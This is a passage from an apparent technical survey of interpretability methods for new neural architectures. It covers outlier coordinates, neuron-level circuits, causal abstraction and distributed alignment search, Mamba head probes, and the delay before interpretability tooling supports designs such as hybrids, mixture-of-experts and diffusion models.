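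The axes can even affect what a model learns. An attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating both together doesn't change its output. Singh initialized pairs of transformers that differed only by such a rotation, so both computed the same function. The two stayed indistinguishable when trained with plain gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that set their attention weights differed by 56%.

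### Training without outliers

Efficiency gives designers a reason to remove outliers. Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 saves memory, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values. If the largest number in a vector is 70 and the available values are ten apart, every number between −5 and 5 rounds to zero.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens without producing outliers. They replaced Adam with Muon everywhere except in the embedding matrices. Muon treats the gradient of a weight matrix as one object. It splits the gradient $G$ into two rotations and a list of stretch factors $\Sigma$, then drops the stretch factors:

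$$G = U \Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; U V^\top .$$

Rotating the gradient rotates the update with it. Park and colleagues also used a normalisation with one learned scale for the whole vector. They added a trained matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers Adam creates there. They can merge this matrix into the embeddings after training.

In 4-bit arithmetic, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a comparison model trained with Adam averaged 26.5 and scored close to chance on several of them. The new recipe took about 2% more training time. In shorter runs at full precision, the two recipes scored almost the same (41.4 and 41.5), which is more evidence that the outliers do nothing useful. Switching from Adam to Muon alone lowered kurtosis only from 1,819 to 1,575 above the normal distribution's value of 3, while all three changes together lowered it to 0.04 above. The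 changes add so little overhead that an automated search that selects for efficient inference would probably keep them if it found them.

Interpretability would lose little if a model had no outlier coordinates. Most tools work with directions, and every direction is still there after a rotation. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't represent anything in the text, because the same ones are large whatever the input. Sparse autoencoders might even be easier to train without outliers, since their training penalises squared error, and a few huge coordinates can dominate that error.

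Methods that edit stream coordinates one by one, as Sunku Mohan and colleagues seem to have done in Mamba, would be less useful in a model without outliers, because a coordinate there is probably no better a place to intervene than a random direction. Many heads in the model that Park and colleagues trained still put most of their attention on the first token, so one oddity of attention patterns remains.

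### Designs that would remove the neuron basis

A different training algorithm doesn't remove the axes of the MLP neurons, because those come from the nonlinearity. A designer would have to replace the nonlinearity with one that gives the same result whether a vector is rotated before or after it. For a single vector, a theorem that Singh adapts from earlier work by Villar and colleagues allows only one kind, which multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends on its length. For example, a layer that halved every vector shorter than 2 would turn $(1, -1)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, and rotating the vector before the layer and back afterward wouldn't change the result. The individual numbers in that layer would be as arbitrary as those in the residual stream.

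Existing redesigns still have a privileged basis. Gated MLPs, which most current language models use, multiply two vectors entry by entry, and this fixes the axes just as ReLU does. Mamba has no MLP layers, but it applies a nonlinearity, gate and recurrence to each channel separately, so its channels are also a privileged basis. Endy and colleagues relied on this when they sorted channels by how fast their state decays.

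Whether the individual coordinates of a recurrent state are worth interpreting can depend on a seemingly minor choice, how the layer applies decay. Gated DeltaNet applies one decay rate to a head's whole state, so rotating the keys and queries together doesn't change how its delta rule works. In Kimi Delta Attention, the same rotation would mix coordinates that decay at different rates. Attention-only models, such as the small ones in which researchers first found induction heads, have no MLP neurons.

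### From single neurons to circuits

A privileged basis makes neurons worth checking, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them has a clear meaning. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the wrong unit of analysis because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This was the main argument for sparse autoencoders, which learn their own directions and so don't need a privileged basis.

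Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output, after the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ had mixed the neurons' values and mapped them into the stream's coordinates. Arora and colleagues used the values before that step.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on choosing the right verb after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the answer is "have" and not "has". They ranked the units by estimated importance, kept the top ones as a circuit and set all the others to their average values. They then scored the circuit by

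$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

Here $m$ is the right verb's score minus the wrong verb's, and "nothing" is the model with every unit set to its average. A circuit that scores 1 does as well as the whole model. Circuits made of neurons needed about a hundredth as many units as circuits made of output coordinates. Both describe the same layers, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of axes.

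Sparse autoencoders still did slightly better at this stage. A new method of estimating importance closed the gap. It holds attention weights and similar factors fixed, much as MambaLRP does in recurrent models, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With this method, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, so the researchers also traced a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one neuron in layer 23 usually made the model answer with the state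 instead of its capital.

These interventions show that some neurons have a clear causal role, but only 23 were picked by hand, and more than 200 others in the circuit have no such description. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group and label them automatically.

### How many neurons have one meaning

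Two studies from the interpretability company Goodfire went further in late 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

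Part of the change comes from what counts as a single function. According to Cammarata, a neuron often starts by detecting a narrow pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Cammarata calls the 90% figure a broad pointer. It is preliminary, and it depends on how many weak activations are counted and how similar two uses must be to count as one.

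The essay's findings on image models are more relevant to new architectures. In the original InceptionV1, an image classifier used in early circuit research, almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable. When Cammarata applied later architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. People had designed those improvements to help deep layers learn better, not to make them interpretable. Cammarata also reports that results for Kimi K3, which uses recurrence instead of attention in most layers, are similar to those for Qwen, so interpretable neurons don't seem to depend on attention in every layer.

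Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The comparison passages were random, though, which made the task easier than separating closely related ones. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% as much of the damage as the best possible simulation could have.

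The finding about weak activations comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number to interpret per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

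inneratom-ai also found that in two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent focus came from the router's sorting of tokens. Nobody has yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

### What neurons write

Most older objections to neurons concern what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

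They read these outputs with the Jacobian lens, so their labels can only be as accurate as the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add noise to the average the lens is based on, and offer a corrected version.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

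Shone and Dunlap's (2026) follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Using neurons to detect harmful text without extra training generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

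### When a dictionary is still necessary

The strongest argument for using neurons instead of sparse autoencoders is that neurons are part of the model itself. An autoencoder only approximates the model's activations, and what it misses can affect the model's output. It may also split one concept across several directions. Researchers also have to train a new autoencoder for each model, whereas neurons need no extra training.

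None of this helps with the residual stream, which has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra features into the stream but not into the MLP neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, analysts could read MLP layers directly but would still need a learned dictionary for the stream between them.

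It is harder to say whether this division holds in the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the Goodfire methods apply to models with secret architectures, but thinks some of the work should carry over. An analyst with access to a model's code can check for an elementwise nonlinearity before running anything. If an AI-designed layer lacked one, like the length-based layer above, sparse autoencoders would still run on its activations, but the layer would have no neurons to compare with the autoencoders' features.

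## Causal interventions that do not depend on the architecture

Activation patching should work on almost any architecture, but it shows only that a value affects the output, not what the value represents. Causal abstraction goes further by comparing the effects of patches with the predictions of a human-written algorithm. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems. Causal abstraction is the strongest candidate for a method that would work on any architecture.

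### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then $S + c$. On the base input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm computes $S = 3$ and outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes $S = 9$ and outputs 15. An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on the base input but sets $S$ to its value from the source, so the output becomes $9 + 3 = 12$.

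The researcher then does the same to the network, copying the activations that seem to hold $S$ from the source run into the base run. If the network outputs 12, its output matches the algorithm's. If those activations held only $a$, the output would be 9, and if they held the final total, it would be 15.

One agreement proves little. An algorithm that first adds $b$ and $c$ also predicts 12 here, because $1 + (5 + 6) = 12$. The source (7, 5, 6) separates the two, since the first algorithm now predicts 15 and the other still predicts 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

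$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,\text{network}(b_i \mid h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = \text{algorithm}(b_i \mid S \leftarrow S(s_i))\,\right].$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source of pair $i$, $h$ is the chosen activation, and the arrow means "set to".

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the underlying relation for any causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An alignment assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm, and a function $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

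$$\tau\big(\text{network under intervention } i\big) = \text{algorithm under intervention } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart $\omega(i)$ in the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change in the algorithm.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't mention attention, layers or tokens, so the variables can be neurons, entries of a recurrent state or parallel residual streams. Geiger and colleagues apply it to a sorting algorithm with infinitely many variables, and other researchers have used it to study weather patterns and human brains.

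### Learning which direction holds a variable

A network may not store $S$ in any single neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs "true" when the sum of these values exceeds 1.8, which gives the correct answer for all four possible inputs.

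The hidden numbers are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) for the source (1, 1). If the first hidden number held the first input, copying it from the source would change the answer to "true". But the new sum is $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate from the source and rotates back, the hidden numbers become (0.60, 1.28) and the answer changes to "true", because the network stores the first input as a combination of both hidden numbers.

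Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the angle. The researcher picks an activation $h$ and a number of directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The intervention replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along them:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R R^\top \left(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\right).$$

Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the network's weights held fixed, so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method, the researcher had to find the right number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too.

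Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". But there, the variable for "the first word implies the second" could be split into separate representations of the two words. The model had stored the words together but had not yet computed how they were related.

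In the adding example, activations that held $a$ and $b$ separately would also produce 12. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy compares only final outputs, so it does not check the algorithm's intermediate variables or the steps between them.

### Where and when to intervene

DAS searches for directions within an activation, but the analyst must first choose the activation. In a transformer, this usually means choosing a layer and a token position. In a recurrent model, the analyst also has to consider how the state changes as the model processes its input.

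If a recurrent network reads $a$, $b$ and $c$ in turn, copying its state from the source run after the first number makes it output $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$. Copying the state after the second number gives 12, and copying it after the third gives 15. Only the copy made after the second number can test $S$.

Even that test is uninformative if the researcher copies the whole state. After the network reads two numbers, the state holds everything it retains about them, so copying the state is equivalent to running the network on (4, 5, 3). Any network that adds correctly will answer 12, whether its state holds a sum or two separate numbers. The same is true of Mamba if the researcher copies the recurrent state and convolution buffer of every layer. A transformer has no such bottleneck, because later positions can attend directly to $a$ and $b$. To learn how a recurrent model organises what it remembers,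 the researcher therefore has to swap a small part of the state, such as one direction.

Edits to a recurrent state also persist. If the state keeps 90% of its value at each token, about 35% of an edit remains ten tokens later, and the model has used the altered state at every token in between. Paulo and colleagues used this persistence to switch RWKV's reply to French with a single edit. In an interchange test, it can confound the result, because the edit may affect a later step that the algorithm treats as separate. The formal theory can handle this by treating the state at each token as a separate variable, but the analyst must still decide how long the edit should last and, if necessary, restore the original state afterwards.

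A swap can also produce an activation that the network would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. In a recurrent model, later updates then build on that unusual state.

### Several sets of heads for one behaviour

Causal tests can run perfectly well on a new architecture and still not single out one mechanism. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* demonstrates this with the state sink, Mamba's tendency to use large step sizes at boundary tokens such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text. In Mamba-1 each channel has its own step size. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all the channels in a head share one. (These are not attention heads.)

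The researchers wanted to know whether the heads that show this effect are the ones that matter for the model's predictions. For each head, they measured the average of the signal that sets the step size on each of four classes of token, then subtracted its average on other tokens. They called a head a start specialist if this difference exceeded a fixed threshold only for the start marker. In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion weights, this selected 254 heads, about 5% of the total. A second probe selected the same number of heads by how high their activation was, and only 13 heads were in both sets.

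They then silenced each set and measured how much the model's loss rose, compared with silencing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the difference in nats. A rise of one nat means the typical probability the model gives the correct token falls to about 37% of what it was.

| Model and tokens scored | Start specialists | Highest activation | Specialists without shared heads | Highest activation without shared heads |
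|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, both full sets do more damage than random heads, so a researcher who ran only one probe could have concluded that its heads were the circuit. The last row is the clearest case because the two sets have no heads in common. In the other three rows, only one of the two sets still does more damage than random heads once the shared heads are excluded. The evidence that neither probe finds the whole mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two sets are interchangeable.

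The signal that identified the heads also does not explain their importance. Removing the part of the step size that depends on the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The larger model needed the start specialists to find a fact planted in a text of 1,024 tokens. It succeeded in all 30 trials normally and in all 30 with random heads silenced, but in none with the start specialists silenced.

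In Mamba-1, by contrast, changing the step size of the selected channels raised the loss at the start of a text, by 3.02 nats in a small model and 1.71 in a larger one. This intervention was stronger, however, because it also removed the constant part of the step size. The researchers suspect that Mamba-2, by sharing one step size across each head, spreads the processing of each kind of token over overlapping groups of heads. Four Pythia transformers showed no comparable overlap. Grouping Mamba-1's channels at random did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, so coarser units alone can't explain it, but the two designs also differ in other ways.

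If the explanation is right, any new design that shares a gate across many channels could have the same problem. As a quick check, the researchers recommend running a second probe of a different kind and then silencing the heads that only one of the two probes selected.

### When the map does the work

DAS rotates an activation before swapping part of it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explored replacing the rotation with any reversible function $\varphi$, called an alignment map. The researcher applies $\varphi$ to the source and base activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies the inverse of $\varphi$ to recover an ordinary activation.

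They proved that under mild conditions such a map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. This is possible because two of the conditions require every input to leave a different activation vector and every possible output to have some vector that produces it. A complicated enough map can then identify the inputs from their vectors, compute the algorithm's answer and return a vector that produces that answer. In the adding example, it could identify (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and return a vector that makes the network answer 12. The map would then be carrying out the algorithm, even if the network never computes $a + b$.

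Flexible maps behaved much like this in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the task of comparing two pairs on a small three-layer network. With rotations, accuracy fell substantially at the third layer, which suggested that the two equality variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With a reversible neural network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. A flexible map even reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

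Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on the task of choosing the unrepeated name in a sentence. The algorithm they tried to align with the models had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. These maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with two small trained models that never learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training. Rotations, which are linear maps, followed the model's real ability much more closely. The researchers' intuition was that this favoured linear maps, but they could not justify it formally. Even the rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

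Several different algorithms can also fit the same network, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows. A high score for one algorithm therefore does not rule out others that the researcher has not tested.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that networks store variables along directions, which has held up fairly well in language models so far. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote that they knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable stored non-linearly.

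They do describe an exception in small recurrent networks, which Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol as the direction of a vector and the symbol's position as the vector's order of magnitude. If a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, one much larger than the other, so no rotation could separate them. The exception matters for new architectures because it suggests that a restriction that suits transformers could hide real variables in other kinds of network.

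Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that encodes whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, and separately has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender, but a linear map can connect the gender encoding to the verb direction.

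Suppose the first coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model picks a singular verb when the second coordinate is negative and a plural verb when it is positive. The base "man" is at (−1, −5) and the source "woman" is at (1, −5). Swapping along a direction halfway between the axes moves the base to (0, −4), and the verb stays singular. A swap along rotated axes can never move an activation further than the distance between the two inputs, which is 2 here. A linear map that also stretches can turn the same difference of 2 into a shift of 10 in the second coordinate. This moves the base to (−1, 5) and makes the verb plural, so the intervention works even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb.

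This kind of false variable appeared in Pythia with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Another appeared in a less artificial case, Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers. The variable was supposed to record whether to carry a one. With the base 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11, which needs no carry, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had not found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map did.

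When they deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, however, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting random planes had about as little effect. This is good evidence that Llama doesn't normally use the plane, but not proof, because models can compensate for missing parts. The lookup in Qwen3.5 also kept working after the address block that controlled it was deleted.

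In a second check, which doesn't rely on deletion, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane and recorded the model's answers. In the carry example, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In real subject-verb agreement, these directions overlapped, and unmodified inputs already lay in the region that produced their answer. Rotations can fail too, since a similar theorem covers them under stricter conditions.

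### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the 2025 theorem but don't think that restricting the maps is always necessary. A complicated map still gives a researcher real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs not used to find the map. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency.

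The 2025 experiments give this reply some support. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low, apparently because the map had memorised the training names.

Ordinary held-out examples are not enough, because the flexible maps and the false carry variable both did well on them. The new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones that a memorised or accidental connection would fail on them, and there is no general rule for how different that is. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) suggests identifying the inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree completely, which is more informative than reporting one average score.

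### What each new architecture requires

The definition, the interchange procedure, the score and the tests on new inputs work on any differentiable architecture whose activations a researcher can edit. DAS does too, since it needs only gradients and an activation vector. The researcher still has to supply an algorithm to test. If a network uses a method nobody has thought of, every candidate may score badly, and the researcher can't tell from the scores what the right algorithm is.

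The analyst also needs a list of everything that carries information past the point of the swap. In a transformer, the list contains the residual stream and the stored keys and values. A hybrid adds recurrent states and convolution buffers, and a model with attention residuals adds the stored outputs of earlier layers. If the analyst overlooks one of them, the original value can reach the output by that route, and the network will seem not to use the variable. For an AI-designed model, the analyst should be able to get the list from the code, even if nobody understands why the design works.

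How the model stores variables is harder to establish, because reading the code isn't enough. One option is to train small models of the new design on tasks with a known intermediate variable and check whether a rotation finds it. If only a more flexible map succeeds, researchers can fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network as a control. If it scores as well there, it hasn't found anything the network learned.

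## How long tools take to follow a new architecture

Even a method that suits any architecture needs someone to set it up on each new one, and past architectures give some idea of how long that takes. The delay depends on whether we count to the first interpretability study of a design, however rough, or to mature tooling, which comes much later. Mature tooling here means a maintained software library that exposes the model's internals, sparse dictionaries that anyone can download, circuit tracing that runs on the model, and a circuit that a separate team has replicated.

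### From a design to its early studies

| Architecture | Published | Early interpretability work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Attention visualisation, 2019; circuits framework, December 2021 | About 2 years; 4.5 years |
| Mixture of experts in transformers | By 2021 | No clear starting point | Not measurable |
| Mamba | December 2023 | Spring 2024 | 3 to 5 months |
| Hybrids in production use | 2025 | Autumn 2026 | About a year or more |
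| Masked diffusion language models | 2021 as a method; Dream-7B in 2025 | Circuit comparison, 2026 | About a year after Dream |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | 31 December 2025 | March 2026 | Under 3 months |

These delays are upper limits, since there may be earlier studies that drew little attention. Mixture-of-experts models keep the residual stream and the attention heads, so many transformer tools already ran on them and their delay has no clear starting point.

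The transformer has two dates because its first studies did not lead directly to circuit analysis. Barez and colleagues trace attention visualisation to 2019, and researchers soon disputed whether attention patterns explain anything. Elhage and colleagues published their circuits framework in 2021. They had to invent much of their method, whereas researchers studying Mamba in 2024 could adapt lenses, patching and editing from work on transformers. The shorter delay for Mamba is therefore only weak evidence that researchers have become faster.

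The figure for hyper-connections also understates the delay. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public catalogue of model designs, dates the DeepSeek paper to 31 December 2025, but the unconstrained version had existed since 2024. The March 2026 study also used a small model that its researchers had to train themselves. Zhao and colleagues analysed a released model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only in September.

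Tools took longer to reach hybrids, although the models' weights were public. In November 2025, PyTorch (2025) gave Qwen3-Next, Nemotron Nano 2, MiniMax-Text-01 and Granite 4.0 as examples. Studies of what their attention and recurrent layers each do came about a year later.

### How far each architecture is from mature tooling

Interpretability tools for the transformer took about eight years to develop. TransformerLens appeared in 2022, sparse autoencoders reached models with billions of weights by mid-2024, and circuit tracing followed in 2025. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied that method to a circuit that another team had described in GPT-2 in 2023. The circuit lets the model pick a year later than the one in the prompt. The researchers judged that the method could find interesting structure semi-autonomously, but they saw hints that the trained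 stand-in for GPT-2 may represent the computation differently than GPT-2 does.

Newer architectures have only some of these tools. For Mamba, Nagaraj and colleagues found no robust public dictionary for the middle layers of the model they studied, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not finish their circuit. For hyper-connections, *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, an informal forum study, tried the logit lens on one stream and on sums of streams, and left circuit methods to future work.

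In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the field's methods as mostly tied to transformers. They wrote that transformer studies had not addressed how to follow a cause through successive updates of a recurrent state.

### What the libraries support

Researchers can access a new model's raw activations almost immediately. nnsight, whose version 0.8.4 came out on 23 November 2026, works with any model written in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks. Researchers write Python code that reads or overwrites a layer's output, and the library runs it as the model computes. Zeroing the first layer of GPT-2 and reading a later one takes a few lines of code. The same code can run on a remote server when a model is too large for the researcher's machine.

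The researcher still has to know which module does what. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a small library built on nnsight that gives the parts of different models the same names. GPT-2 and Llama store their layers under different names, so code written for one fails on the other. An update to Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for loading open models, made the layers of Qwen and Llama return a bare array instead of a list containing one. Older code that took the first item of the list would now get the array's entry for the first text in the batch. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments.

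nnterp expects every layer to contain an attention part and an MLP. The list of tested models includes several mixture-of-experts designs but no Mamba and no hybrid. One of the automatic checks confirms that attention weights sum to one, which Mamba's hidden attention weights need not do. Access to the numbers inside an MLP, which anyone studying neurons needs, was still future work in November 2025. So was access to the router scores in mixture-of-experts models.

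Attention weights are available only if the model runs a slower version of its attention code, because the fast version never returns them as a separate value. A recurrent layer has the same problem when one fused operation processes the whole text. The state after each token exists only inside that operation, so someone has to write a slower version before anyone can patch that state.

TransformerLens offers more ready-made analysis than nnsight, but this has delayed its support for new architectures. Until 2026 its developers rebuilt each architecture inside the library, and Larson (2026) concedes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models "lagged behind the field". Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original model instead, using a short file called an adapter to identify which module is the embedding, which is the attention and so on. The number of supported architecture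 families rose from roughly two dozen to 48. They include several hybrids and two versions of Mamba, which was 28 months old when version 3.0 came out. Larson calls the Mamba and hybrid versions "rough, proof-of-concept implementations" and lists full support as work for the following year.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have been in wide use far longer than hybrids, and libraries support them better. TransformerLens, for instance, has an adapter for DeepSeek V3 and R1, documented in its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.deepseek_v3 module*.

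Mixture-of-experts layers still cause a problem that ordinary MLP layers don't. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert, and the error then grows. This matters most when a library rebuilds a model instead of wrapping it, since the copy may send the same text through different experts than the original does.

The number of possible expert combinations also makes circuits harder to find. A layer that picks 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible combinations, while a layer that picks 8 of 256 has about 400 trillion. Each token in a prompt uses only one combination per layer, so analysing a single prompt remains feasible. But a circuit meant to explain a whole behaviour has to cover the experts the router picks across all the prompts that show that behaviour. Barez and colleagues list this as one reason circuit discovery is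 difficult in current models.

### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a text full of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Many are transformers, so their parts are familiar. However, each position can attend to both earlier and later text, and there is no single next token whose score an analyst can track.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested circuit methods on two of these models. Dream-7B was trained further from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B from Llama 2, so the researchers could compare each with the model it came from. They scored every connection by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000 in each model. To adapt the method, they kept the blanks identical in the two versions of each prompt and combined the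 scores over the filling-in steps.

They summarised where the important computation happens by an average depth,

$$\text{centre of gravity} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell},$$

where $A_\ell$ is the total score of the components in layer $\ell$. On choosing the unrepeated name, the centre moved slightly later, from 17.5 in Qwen to 20.4 in Dream, and the models shared about 320 of their 1,000 connections. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it moved from 16.5 to 4.8 and they shared about 16. The Llama pair showed the same shift in depth.

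Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training reorganises the model most on tasks that depend on the whole text. The depth results fit that conclusion better than the shared connections do. Qwen and Dream shared more connections when filling a gap in a passage, which depends on the text on both sides, than when choosing a name. The Countdown comparison also covers only the puzzles that both models solved, about 20% of the total.

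The tools carried over from Qwen to Dream with small changes, but the circuits often did not. A researcher who already had a circuit for Countdown in Qwen would have had to start again in Dream, even though Dream inherited Qwen's weights and nearly all of its architecture.

### What sets the delay

Outside researchers nearly always need public weights. The March 2024 collection *Transformers compatible Mamba*, from state-spaces, let anyone load Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion weights with standard software, and the first studies appeared that spring. For hyper-connections, Peng and colleagues had no comparable models to load. If a company keeps its architecture secret, outsiders can't start at all, though the company's own staff can start before release.

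The hybrids show that public weights aren't enough. They have most of the structure the tools need, so a lack of attention from researchers seems the more likely cause of the delay in supporting them. There is no good count of how many people work on each architecture, but the libraries clearly depend on very few. Larson took over as primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when the previous maintainer had to step back. Version 3.0 had already been in development for more than a year. An earlier funding request, Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, cites the work of rebuilding and checking each architecture as the reason for the new system.

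Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) records nine additions between 2 and 5 November 2026, including another Kimi hybrid. Some of these models may have been released before they were added, and many differ only slightly from existing ones. Even so, a few volunteers could not write detailed studies at that rate.

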